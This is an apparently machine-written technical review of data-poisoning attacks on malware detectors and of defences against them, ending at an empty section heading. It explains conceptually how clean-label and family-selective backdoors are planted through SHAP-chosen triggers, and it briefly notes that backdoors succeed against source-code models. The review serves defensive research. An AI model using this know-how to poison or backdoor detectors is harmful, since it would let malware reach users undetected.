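# Detecting and filtering poisoned samples in malware training sets

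## How malware detectors are trained and what a poisoned sample is

Malware detection means deciding whether a file is malicious, preferably before anyone runs it. Antivirus companies long relied on signatures, patterns that match known threats, and now combine them with machine-learning classifiers. A classifier takes measurements from a file and returns a score, and the product treats the file as malware if the score is above some threshold. Engineers build the classifier by fitting a model to a large collection of past files, each labeled malicious or benign. Researchers call the benign files goodware.

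In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants files in a detector's training set so that the next version of the detector misses a particular piece of malware. This is possible because most of the files come from outside the company that trains the detector.

### From upload to retraining

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built a public dataset from files, such as Windows programs, that people uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that runs about 70 antivirus products on the files it receives. The team fetched VirusTotal's report on each file within a day of the upload, and again at least 90 days later. They also made sure that any file that looked benign had been rescanned at least 30 days after it first appeared. They labeled a file benign if no product flagged it in the latest scan, and malicious if at least five products with no known business ties to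 one another flagged it. They discarded the rest.

The delay matters because no product flagged 6,315 of the malicious files in their collection at first, but enough products flagged them a month or more later for them to be labeled malicious. The team also dropped any file that closely resembled one already chosen from the same week. This step would probably remove most of a batch of near-identical poisoned files, but not most of a batch built from many different programs.

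Next, software reduces the file to a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the file. The model is fitted only to these vectors, so it treats two very different programs similarly if their vectors are similar.

Commercial pipelines work in much the same way. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that security companies acquire labelled files from platforms that accept uploads from anyone, and may add a small set of their own vetted files. They need tens to hundreds of millions of samples. Goodware, or harmless software, is the harder kind to collect because it comes in so many versions, is built with so many compilers, and often includes custom programs that only one firm uses. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists two more sources: the antivirus software on customers' machines,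 and honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attacks.

Malware and goodware change over time, which researchers call concept drift, so an older detector gradually loses accuracy. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the goodware, so drift over that period did little harm. But it did clearly worse on 75 malware families that had no files in the training set. Vendors therefore have to keep retraining on new outside files, and each round gives an attacker another chance to insert poisoned samples.

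### Dense and sparse feature vectors

Most experiments on poisoned malware data use EMBER, a public dataset of feature vectors from Windows executables. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released the first version without the programs themselves, because copyright prevents sharing much benign software. Some entries in an EMBER vector are direct measurements, such as the file's size, the number of functions it imports from system libraries, or the number of strings in it that look like web addresses. Others come from the hashing trick. Because no fixed list covers every function name a program might import, a hash function assigns each name to one of 1,024 numbered bins, and the vector records what lands in each bin. Another 256 entries give the share of each possible byte value in the file. The vector is dense, meaning that almost any program fills a large part of it with non-zero numbers.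 These numbers are on many different scales.

Android research mostly uses a different design, introduced in *Drebin* by Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014). They collected every string of certain kinds from the apps in their dataset: requested permissions and hardware, component names, calls to sensitive functions, and network addresses. Each distinct string became one yes/no entry in a vector, about 545,000 in all. An app that sends premium text messages has a 1 for the permission to send SMS and a 1 for telephony hardware. Each app contains only a small share of the strings, so its vector is sparse, with a 0 for nearly every entry. Yang and colleagues cut a version of this feature set down to 10,000 entries, and the average app still had only about 50 ones.

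Setting twenty more features to one is a large change for an app that had fifty, while an altered file size or section count in an EMBER vector is a single value among more than two thousand others. A defence that measures how far a file lies from its neighbours will therefore behave differently on the two kinds of vector.

Drebin is also the name of the dataset that Arp and colleagues published. The dataset is old, but *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) found that Drebin's features were still competitive on newer apps, though models built on function calls did better. Researchers get recent apps from AndroZoo, a growing archive that collects apps from Google Play and other sources and attaches antivirus results to each one. *DroidRL* (2022) reported that it held about 16 million apps.

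| Dataset | Files | Feature vector | Malicious if | Benign if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, first release | 1.1 million, of which 800,000 have labels | 2,351 numbers | more than 40 products flag it | no product flags it |
| EMBER2024 | 3.2 million in six formats | 2,568 numbers | at least 5 unrelated products flag it | no product flags it after a re-scan |
| Drebin | 123,453 benign, 5,560 malicious | about 545,000 yes/no entries | at least 2 products flag it | fewer than 2 flag it |
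| AndroZoo sample of Yang and colleagues | 134,759 benign, 14,775 malicious | 10,000 yes/no entries | at least 4 products flag it | no product flags it |

The labelling rule for Drebin in the table follows *How Does It Detect A Malicious App?* (2021). Many later papers use an edition of EMBER that came between the two releases shown, with files from 2018 and 2,381 features. The labelling thresholds differ a good deal, which affects how hard the task is. Anderson and Roth called their dataset relatively easy, since a file that more than 40 products recognise is seldom hard to detect.

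Detectors that use feature vectors like EMBER's are usually gradient-boosted decision trees, commonly built with the open-source library LightGBM. A decision tree sorts files by a chain of threshold tests, and boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. Anderson and Roth's baseline had 100 trees and took three hours to train on a 2015 laptop. It caught about 93% of malware, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of goodware files. The main alternative is a small neural network. Severi and colleagues used one with four layers, and Yang and colleagues used one with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. Drebin's own detector is simpler than either type, giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights of the features present.

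### Kinds of poisoning

A poisoned sample is a training file that an attacker has made or altered to change what the model learns. The simplest kind has the wrong label. In label flipping, for example, malware is labeled benign in the training set, so the model learns to classify similar malware as benign. Research on image classifiers uses the term "dirty-label attacks" for poisoning with wrong labels, as in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

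In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) modified real malware until a detector no longer recognised it. They then added it to the training set of a LightGBM model with benign labels, as might happen if the labelling tool also misclassified it. When these files made up just 0.5% of the training data, the share of disguised malware that evaded the retrained model rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The training set covered only a few malware families, so the increase may not be as large with a broader one. The same kind of file with correct labels made the detector better at catching disguised malware, which indicates that the incorrect labels caused the damage.

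An attacker seldom controls the labels, though, because they come from dozens of independent antivirus products, sometimes after weeks of delay. Severi and colleagues therefore argued in 2020 that a realistic attack has to work with correct labels, and most later research on malware backdoors has made the same assumption.

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model classify a file as benign whenever a certain set of feature values, called the trigger, appears. To plant a clean-label backdoor, the attacker alters harmless programs so that their feature vectors contain the trigger, then submits them. The programs remain harmless, so the benign label is correct. When the model is retrained on data that includes this dense group of benign files sharing the trigger, its decision boundary shifts to fit them. The attacker then gives the malware the same feature values so that the model classifies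 it as benign.

Harmless programs, or goodware, are easier to alter successfully than malware. When Severi and colleagues ran altered Windows files in a sandbox, an isolated test system, the goodware always kept its benign label, but the malware kept its malicious function in only 61% to 66% of cases. Planting the poison was therefore more reliable than altering the malware, though a determined malware author could presumably do better.

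In the original version, the backdoor lets through any malware with the trigger. Yang and colleagues, who developed the Jigsaw Puzzle attack, observed that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's work but their own. The attack therefore uses a family-selective backdoor, which is meant to hide one malware family and leave the detection of all others intact. Its trigger complements traits the family already shares. The poisoned files made up 0.1% of the training set. When the target was the Android family Leadbolt, 92.7% of its triggered samples got through, compared with 8.7% of other malware with the same trigger. The backdoor was less selective when the target was a family called Cussul, where the trigger also hid 66% of other malware.

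Attackers can alter only a small part of the feature vector, so they use importance scores to choose the trigger's features. In EMBER's first release, 2,316 of the 2,351 features come from hashing and are hard to control by editing a file. Severi and colleagues could change just 17 of the others independently. They chose among these using SHAP, which splits a model's score for a file into one contribution per feature, positive if the feature pushes the score towards "malicious" and negative if it pushes it towards "benign". Adding up the contributions over many files shows which features influence the model most, and so where a few thousand poisoned files are most likely to move the decision boundary. A backdoor whose trigger is chosen this way is called explanation-guided. Defenders can compute the same scores and greatly narrow a filter's search by limiting it to the most important features.

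### What each side knows and controls

In most of these studies, the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can query some version of the model, or train a substitute to compute importance scores. They can add a small number of files to the training set, but they cannot control the labels or access the training process.

Assuming that the attacker knows the features is a strong assumption, but the attack still works when the other assumptions are weakened. In the 2020 study by Severi and colleagues, an attacker with a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with all of it. An attacker limited to 17 features, a substitute model, a fifth of the data and a stealthier trigger still lowered the detection of triggered malware by about 11 percentage points when 1% of the training set was poisoned, and by up to 40 points when 4% was.

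The defender has the whole training set, including any poisoned samples, and enough computing power to cluster it and train several models. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, note that malware detectors are small and take fairly little computing power to retrain, and many defences depend on this. Against a clean-label attack, the defender can also assume that the poisoned samples are among the files labelled benign. The defender doesn't know the trigger or whether an attack has taken place.

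Researchers disagree about whether to assume that the defender also has a clean reference set, meaning files it has verified as free of poison. In 2020 Severi and colleagues assumed that a security company has a small one. The 2024 paper dropped the assumption because checking such files takes expert analysis and costs far more than checking photographs or text.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

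Engineers normally judge a retrained detector on a test set of files kept out of training. A backdoor changes the verdict only on malware that carries the trigger, and the test set contains almost none of this malware because the attacker has usually not released any yet.

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) report two backdoored detectors whose ordinary test scores didn't show which one was dangerous. On the 2018 edition of EMBER, one detector scored 97.92% on the ordinary test but let through 98.87% of malware containing the trigger. The other scored 97.66%, and its backdoor mostly failed, letting through 5.81%.

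Mislabelled malware is just as hard to notice. In Košťál and Jureček's experiment, the F1 score, a common measure that combines missed malware and false alarms, was 0.9960 both before and after the poisoning. To detect the poisoning, the defender would need test files that contain the trigger, and so would have to know the trigger. Adding more test files without the trigger would not help.

### Measuring attacks and defences

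In the main defence experiments of the 2020 study, the training set holds 600,000 labelled files, half of them goodware, and the attacker adds 6,000 poisoned ones. The poisoning rate is 1%, measured against the original 600,000 files. It would be 2% if measured against the original goodware alone, so a reported rate is hard to interpret unless its base is given.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered malware that the poisoned model classifies as benign, counting only malware that a clean model normally detects. Other malware is excluded because it evades detection without a backdoor. In one run against LightGBM, the rate was about 41%.

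In 2020, Severi and colleagues reported the poisoned model's accuracy on triggered malware, which was 0.5935 in this run, rather than the attack success rate, which is 1 minus that accuracy. A lower number in their results therefore means a stronger attack. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, accuracy fell to 3%, meaning that 97% of the triggered malware evaded detection.

In the same run, a clustering-based filter applied before training removed 3,825 of the 6,000 poisoned files. Its poison recall, the share of poisoned files it removed, was about 64%. The filter also removed 102,251 goodware files, roughly a third of all the goodware, so fewer than 4% of the discarded files were poisoned. The remaining 2,175 poisoned files made up about 0.44% of the reduced training set, and the attack success rate after retraining was still about 26%.

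The false positive rate is the share of goodware that the final detector labels malicious, so it does not include the goodware discarded in the example. The unpoisoned LightGBM model in that study had a false positive rate of 1.12%, or 1,120 false alarms on 100,000 harmless files. A filter can raise this rate indirectly, because a detector trained on fewer kinds of harmless software may mistake more of them for malware. Vendors watch the rate closely because, as Severi and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper, a false alarm disrupts a customer's work and usually requires a prompt investigation.

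### Five views and four questions

Supporters of statistical filters hold that poisoned samples differ measurably from the rest, so general tools for finding outliers and clusters can remove them before training. Others think these tools need rebuilding for security data, to account for facts such as the attacker's reliance on a few important features. Supporters of robust training and model repair expect some poison to get in, and try to limit or undo its effect on the model. Voting divides the training data among many models, so that a few poisoned files can affect only a few votes. It can also provide a certificate, a proof that a prediction would stay the same if an attacker had altered at most a stated number of training files. A final group relies on provenance, the record of where a file came from, when, and who handled it, and makes little attempt to judge the file itself.

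These views differ on four questions. The first is whether poisoned files stand out at all in malware features, given how varied ordinary goodware is. The second is whether defences that work against a general backdoor still work when the attacker protects a single malware family or uses very few samples. The third is whether a defender can get enough data known to be clean, at a price that makes it useful. The fourth is whether an audit can tell poisoning from ordinary change, since every retrained detector differs somewhat from the one before.

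## The case for statistical filters: poisoned samples differ from the rest

The argument for filtering is that a backdoor trigger works only if the model relies on it, and a model that relies on it must process the samples containing it differently from the rest. In 2018, two groups working on image classifiers argued that this difference is large enough to measure, so a defender can find poisoned samples without knowing the trigger. Researchers later tried the two groups' filters on malware, along with isolation forests and density clustering, two general tools that don't need a neural network.

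### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studied neural networks that classify photographs. The inner layers turn each image into a list of numbers, its learned representation, which the last layer uses to pick a class. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in each of several photographs of planes and adds them to the training set labeled "bird". In these images only the changed pixel predicts the label, so training gives it a lot of weight. The poisoned images then end up some distance from the real birds in the learned representation, even though one pixel hardly changes the picture.

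The filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. For each class, take the representations of all samples with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these centred vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector, which a standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition provides.
4. Project each centred vector onto that direction and square the result. This is the sample's score.
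5. Remove the samples with the highest scores from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

In a made-up example, a class has ten samples, eight clean and two poisoned. Each sample is represented by two numbers, and the average of all ten representations is (1, 0).

| Samples | Representation | After centring | Score |
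|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 clean | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| 2 clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 2 poisoned | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | 16 |

After centring, the squares of the first coordinates add up to 44 and the squares of the second coordinates add up to 4, so the top direction runs along the first coordinate. Each sample's score is therefore the square of its centred first coordinate. A defender who expects two poisoned samples removes the three samples with the highest scores, which are the two poisoned samples and one clean sample with a score of 4.

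Tran and colleagues also proved that this works when the average clean sample and the average poisoned sample are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. If the squared distance between the two averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some cut-off on the score puts at most a share ε of each group on the wrong side. In the example, σ² is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, so the condition requires a squared distance of at least 15, and the actual value is 25.

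The condition gets harder to meet as poison gets rarer. When poison makes up 10% of the class, the two averages must lie about 8σ apart, and at 2% they must lie about 17σ apart. The constants in the proof are loose, so the filter may succeed with a smaller gap, but rarer poison still needs a larger one.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The attacker added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class, equal to 5% or 10% of that class and 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. Tran and colleagues removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs on the main network. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained (a poison recall of 77%), but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining. A network trained without poisoned images made the attacker's intended mistake on 1.2% of the images.

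The filter did not work on the raw pixels, but the signal was strong in the learned representation. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the top singular value there from 1,017 to 1,884. The length of the class average rose only from 89.4 to 89.7, so a defender who compared class averages would have noticed almost nothing.

Filtering also removes many clean images, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images and filters all ten CIFAR-10 classes removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. The loss is tolerable on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 92% to 93%.

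### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that some attacks were large enough to work but too small for the spectral filter to catch. They planted a one-pixel backdoor in CIFAR-10 with different numbers of poisoned images. With 125 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 63% of triggered test images, but the filter removed it completely only at 512 or more. With 64 to 256, the filter removed mostly clean images, and the retrained model was more vulnerable than one with no defence.

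The small example shows why. If the clean samples at (0, 1) and (0, −1) move to (0, 6) and (0, −6) and the rest stay put, the clean samples vary so much in the second coordinate that the top direction runs along it. The four samples that moved then score 36, and the two poisoned ones score 0. The poison is as far from the clean average as before, but the filter measures in the wrong direction and removes three clean samples.

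SPECTRE deals with this by first estimating how the clean samples vary. A separate step identifies the class under attack, and SPECTRE projects that class's learned representations onto a smaller number of main directions. This is necessary because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions, and the CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions for 5,000 images. A robust estimator, designed to stay roughly accurate even when a known share of the data is bad, then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean samples. The defender uses these to rescale the data so that clean samples vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening.

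In the stretched example, whitening divides the first coordinate by about 0.71 and the second by about 4.24, the clean samples' standard deviations. The poisoned samples then score 50, and no clean sample scores more than 2.

An attacker can also spread poison over several directions. In one attack, some poisoned images contain one trigger pixel and others a different one, and the attacker uses both pixels together at test time. Hayase and colleagues therefore replaced the single-direction score with one that uses all directions but gives more weight to those where the whitened data still vary most. The parameter α sets how strongly the score favors those directions, from equal weighting at zero to using only the top direction at infinity. With 250 poisoned images split between two pixels, filtering by the top direction alone left 97 of them in the training set, while the weighted score with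 α at 4 left 30. With 500 poisoned images and a single pixel, the same two methods left 118 and 0.

The theory behind the estimator assumes that clean samples follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. The defender also has to supply an estimate of the fraction of training samples that are poisoned.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for a separate group of samples instead of the direction that the spectral filters use. They also trained a network on the untrusted data and recorded its activations, the outputs of the neurons, in the last hidden layer. They sorted these by class and reduced each sample's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which breaks data into components that are as statistically independent as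 possible. Then they split each class in two with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

K-means always returns two clusters, whether or not there is any poison, so the defender needs a way to judge them. The easiest is to compare their sizes. Clean classes in these experiments split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.

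The silhouette score measures how much closer samples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A score near 1 means the clusters are distinct, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones 0.13 or more, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. Chen and colleagues suggested a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15, which leaves little room for error.

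They had the most success with a slower check. The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the samples in that cluster. If the model assigns most of them to a class other than their label, they were probably mislabelled.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated clean from poisoned samples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels the same way gave 58.6%. The method also correctly separated all the poisoned samples in a set of traffic signs and a set of film reviews. But these poisoning rates were high. Poisoned samples made up 15% or 33% of the traffic-sign class, because poisoning 10% or less didn't create a working backdoor.

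Poisoned samples may separate from clean ones as much because of their wrong labels as because of the trigger. Chen and colleagues suggested that poisoned samples cluster because they still resemble their original class, which the network must already distinguish from the target class. In a clean-label backdoor, the poisoned samples come from the target class itself, so this difference is missing. The reclassification check would presumably fail too, since a new model should also classify poisoned goodware as benign.

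*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral filter on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The filter was given the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and flagged the 135 highest-scoring images in it. Even so, it caught none of the poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested, and almost half in its best case.

### Isolation forests and density clusters

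Both of these general tools can run directly on a feature vector. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) proposed finding anomalies by how easily they can be separated from the rest of the data, without first modelling what is normal. The algorithm, as restated in *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026), draws a small random sample of the data, picks a feature at random, and picks a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It splits the sample in two at that value, then splits each part again in the same way until every point is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. An unusual point tends to end up alone after few splits. A point's path length h is the number of splits it goes through, averaged over many such trees.

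The score is s = 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits a file takes and c = 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)) − 2(n−1)/n adjusts for the size n of the random sample. For a sample of 256 files, c is about 10.25. A file that takes 10.25 splits on average scores 0.5, one that takes 4 scores 0.76, and one that takes 15 scores 0.36. The defender removes the files with the highest scores.

Each split uses one feature and falls within that feature's range, so the mixed scales of an EMBER vector don't matter. But if a trigger occupies only a few of the thousands of features, most splits will miss it.

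Poisoned files that form a tight cluster cause another problem, called masking, in which the cluster is dense enough to look normal. Small samples reduce masking, as Szalai and Horváth point out for their own related method. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, a sample of 256 files contains fewer than three poisoned files on average, which is too few to form much of a cluster.

Density clustering looks directly for clumps of samples. HDBSCAN, the usual algorithm, could replace k-means in activation clustering, and it would not force every class into exactly two groups. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) describes the first steps. Each point has a core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is short in crowded regions. The algorithm then defines the distance between two points as the largest of their ordinary distance and their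 two core distances. If two files lie 2 apart but the larger of their core distances is 3, the algorithm treats them as 3 apart. This pushes isolated points away from everything else.

Next the algorithm joins all the points into a tree, using the shortest links that connect them, and cuts the links one by one, longest first. *FISHDBC* (2019) explains that a cut counts as a split only if both sides contain at least a minimum number of points. The algorithm keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of distances and labels the remaining points as noise.

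A batch of goodware with the same trigger could then show up as a small, dense cluster, and the defender would not have to guess the number of clusters beforehand. The minimum cluster size still matters, because a smaller batch counts as noise. Computing every distance directly is slow, since 600,000 files make about 180 billion pairs, but *FISHDBC* mentions a faster implementation that avoids this for common distance measures. A more flexible algorithm does not necessarily find more poison. Chen and colleagues tried DBSCAN, which HDBSCAN extends, and found k-means both faster and more accurate on their activations.

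### Image filters in 2025 and 2026

The early results came from easy datasets and obvious triggers, and most of the field kept testing on the same ones for years. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that almost three quarters relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence. They then ran more than 3,000 experiments, using each defence's default settings.

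Spectral signatures did badly on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate, averaged over several attacks and network designs, was 41.4% when 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, 63.5% at 1%, 79.6% at 5% and 95.3% at 20%. Abad and colleagues concluded that the filter did little to reduce attack success, but acknowledged that tuning each defence might have given better results.

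The higher poisoning rates are not a fair test of the original idea, because Tran and colleagues' proof requires poison to make up less than half the class. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 clean training images. If all the mislabelled poison goes into one class, a rate of 5% adds 2,500 poisoned images, and the clean images become the outliers. The 0.5% rate is a fairer test. Poison then makes up about a third of the class, which should be easy to detect, but the backdoor still worked two times in five.

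*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral filter beyond images, using the same steps on models trained on source code. Every attack tested on these models succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

The best recent results on images come from *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the early filters, which needed no trusted data, it assumes that the defender has 30 verified clean images for each class. The method takes each training image's learned representation and subtracts the closest weighted average of the clean images in the same class. The residual is the part that the clean images cannot account for. An unusual but harmless image can also leave a large residual, so the method looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share. If one class has a far stronger common shift than the others, the method scores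 each image in that class by how far its residual points in the shared direction. The cut-off comes from scoring the clean images in the same way.

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested SCR on up to twelve attacks and three datasets. Average poison recall was 99.7% on CIFAR-10, 99.9% on CIFAR-100 and 99.8% on Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. SCR wrongly flagged at most 2% of the clean images on average. After retraining, the attack success rate averaged below 1% on each dataset. A version of SPECTRE that was given the target class and the number of poisoned images in advance averaged 86% recall on CIFAR-10 and about 66% on the other two. SCR also caught 99.4% of the poison in a CIFAR-100 test with 5% of the training set poisoned. This was possible because SCR uses the verified set to determine what a normal image looks like, so it doesn't need poison to be in the minority.

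The experiments also show that the method depends on both the direction of the residual and the comparison between classes. When the researchers scored images by the residual's size instead of its direction, recall on CIFAR-100 dropped to 16%. When they filtered every class without the comparison, recall stayed the same but the method flagged 47% to 63% of the clean images.

That comparison is a problem for malware detection, which usually has just two classes. SCR measures how far each class's shift lies from the median of all classes, divides by the typical distance from the median, and by default investigates a class only if the result is above 10. With two classes, the median is the midpoint and both classes lie equally far from it, so the result can never exceed 1. The defender could filter the goodware anyway, but on clean data that might discard around half of it.

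### What each filter depends on

| Filter | Needs a learned representation | Clean samples should | Poisoned samples should | Defender supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | yes | vary little compared with their distance from the poison | be a minority, shifted in one main direction | upper limit on the number of poisoned samples |
| SPECTRE | yes | be roughly Gaussian | be a minority, shifted in a few directions | estimate of the poisoned share |
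| Activation clustering | yes | form one group | form a second, smaller group | size limit or silhouette cut-off |
| Isolation forest | no | lie close together | be few and scattered | number of files to remove |
| HDBSCAN | no | differ in density from the poison | form a dense clump | minimum cluster size |
| SCR | yes | resemble mixtures of the verified samples | share one shift, in one class out of many | about 30 verified samples per class |

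The first requirement is hard to meet with the most common malware detectors. Gradient-boosted trees have no hidden layer from which to take a representation, so the defender must either train a neural network just for filtering or work with the feature vectors directly. In both 2018 papers, filtering images directly on their pixels failed or did much worse than filtering on a learned representation. That may not hold for EMBER and Drebin features, which experts designed and which carry more meaning than pixels.

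Two experiments suggest that a clean class doesn't have to be uniform for filtering to work. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets and planted backdoors in it, and the filter still removed all the poison. Chen and colleagues got nearly perfect results on a class that combined sevens, eights and nines. But a reviewer of the spectral paper wrote, in comments published by NeurIPS (2018), that the experiments did not test whether harmless outliers would fool the filter. Merging two or three tidy classes doesn't really answer that, because goodware is far more varied and any small group of unusual programs could look like a cluster of poison.

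All the filters except the isolation forest also work best when the poisoned samples share the same trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* notes that spectral and clustering filters are effective against many mislabelled images with a fixed patch, but that older data-cleaning methods perform poorly when the trigger varies between samples. Even a fixed trigger can be too faint for a filter to find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a clustering method that could not separate poisoned samples from clean ones when the trigger was a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

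Finally, statistical filters need enough poison to leave a pattern. Clean-label attacks on images usually require a lot. In the SCR experiments, poisoned images made up 10% to 50% of the target class, and on the two harder datasets Yang, Huang and colleagues left out three of the four attacks because they could not get them to work well enough. The malware attack by Severi and colleagues needed only about 2% of the goodware. Of the filters here, only SPECTRE has a reported success at a lower share. It removed 57 of 62 poisoned images from a class of about 5,000, but those images had the wrong label.

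## The case for filters designed for security data

Filters designed for image data work poorly on security data, according to Severi and colleagues, who tested three of them before building their own filter in 2024. They used CTU-13, a public collection of recorded network traffic, to train models to recognise traffic from the Neris botnet, a network of hijacked computers. With 714 poisoned samples in the training set, 0.5% of the total, spectral signatures deleted 1,000 samples and caught about five poisoned ones, the same number that random deletion would have caught. SPECTRE often failed to finish. Activation clustering never found the poison at any poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, because it flagged small groups of 20 to 100 ordinary samples instead. Severi and colleagues suspect that the small networks used in security don't form the same kind of learned representations as large image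 networks.

Their alternative relies on three features of the malware setting: triggers sit in important features, poison is labelled benign, and detectors are cheap to retrain. The defender can therefore ignore most of the feature vector, leave the malware alone, and train many models just to find out which files to trust. (Checking everything labelled benign also covers malware that slips in with a benign label, though not goodware that someone has got labelled as malicious.)

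### Reject On Negative Impact

The idea of retraining a model to test its data is older than malware backdoors. In the late 2000s, researchers working on spam filters proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The defender trains one model with a new sample and one without it, then compares them on trusted, correctly labelled samples. The defender rejects the new sample if it makes the model clearly worse.

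Suppose a detector classifies 960 of 1,000 trusted files correctly. With file A added to its training set, it classifies 961 correctly, and with file B, 942. The defender keeps A and rejects B. One file can only have such a large effect if the training set is small, so RONI trains the detector on small random samples of the training data, with and without the file, and averages the differences.

RONI requires training at least one extra model for every file it tests. Anderson and Roth's baseline detector took three hours to train, so training 600,000 extra models at that rate would take about 205 years. Using small training samples greatly reduces the time, but the number of models still grows with the number of files.

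In a bachelor's thesis, *Detection and Mitigation of Data Poisoning in Machine Learning Classifiers*, Špác (2026) tries to speed up RONI with a filter called L2-RONI. An L2 filter measures the straight-line distance between a sample and the centre of its class, which takes almost no time but reveals little about how the sample affects the model. L2-RONI combines this filter with RONI, presumably by using distance to decide which files need the slow test. Špác tested it on a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, using two Android datasets, Drebin-215 and LAMDA. The attacks were random label flipping, furthest-first flipping (which picks the samples to mislabel by distance) and a backdoor. L2-RONI was faster than RONI while keeping its accuracy, and it remained effective against furthest-first flipping even at higher poisoning rates.

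RONI is well suited to catching label flipping because a wrong label tends to visibly reduce the model's accuracy on the trusted files. A clean-label backdoor doesn't visibly reduce that accuracy, because the trusted files don't contain the trigger. Each poisoned file also has very little effect on the model by itself, since the backdoor depends on hundreds or thousands of them together. RONI would probably accept nearly all of them.

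### Nested training

Nested training also trains extra models, but it measures how much they disagree about a file instead of how well they perform. *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the explanation-guided backdoor on EMBER. The defender trains an ensemble of deliberately different models and scores every training file with each one. The defender then removes the files the models disagree about and trains the final detector on the rest.

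The method depends on poisoned samples being unusually sensitive to noise in their features. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) explains that a change to the sample or the model sometimes interferes with the trigger, which may flip the verdict. An ordinary sample's verdict doesn't depend on a single set of values, so the same change usually makes less difference. For example, five models' malware scores might range from 0.02 to 0.05 for an ordinary installer, but from 0.02 to 0.55 for a poisoned file.

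This explanation works best for malware that carries the trigger, because without the trigger it looks like malware again. A poisoned training file is real goodware, and many models should still classify it as benign when the trigger stops working. The filter then has to rely on smaller differences in the scores, which will be easier to detect if the attacker has chosen goodware that already looks a bit like malware.

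Ho and colleagues used nested training to raise accuracy on triggered malware from 3.42% to 93.2% on two detector designs trained on poisoned EMBER data. But triggered malware also often got past an unpoisoned detector, and in that case nested training raised accuracy from 3.57% to 93.2%. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than removing poison. Subtracting these accuracies from 100% also doesn't give the attack success rate, because that rate excludes malware that a clean model misses.

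The noise also needs careful tuning. Yudin and colleagues, who built a related check for files submitted to a trained model, point out that too little noise leaves the trigger working, while too much makes the verdicts on ordinary files unstable as well. This kind of filter also needs the training data. According to *PBP*, a paper on repairing backdoored malware classifiers, filters that rely on ensemble disagreement don't suit machine learning sold as a service.

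### Cleaning with explanations

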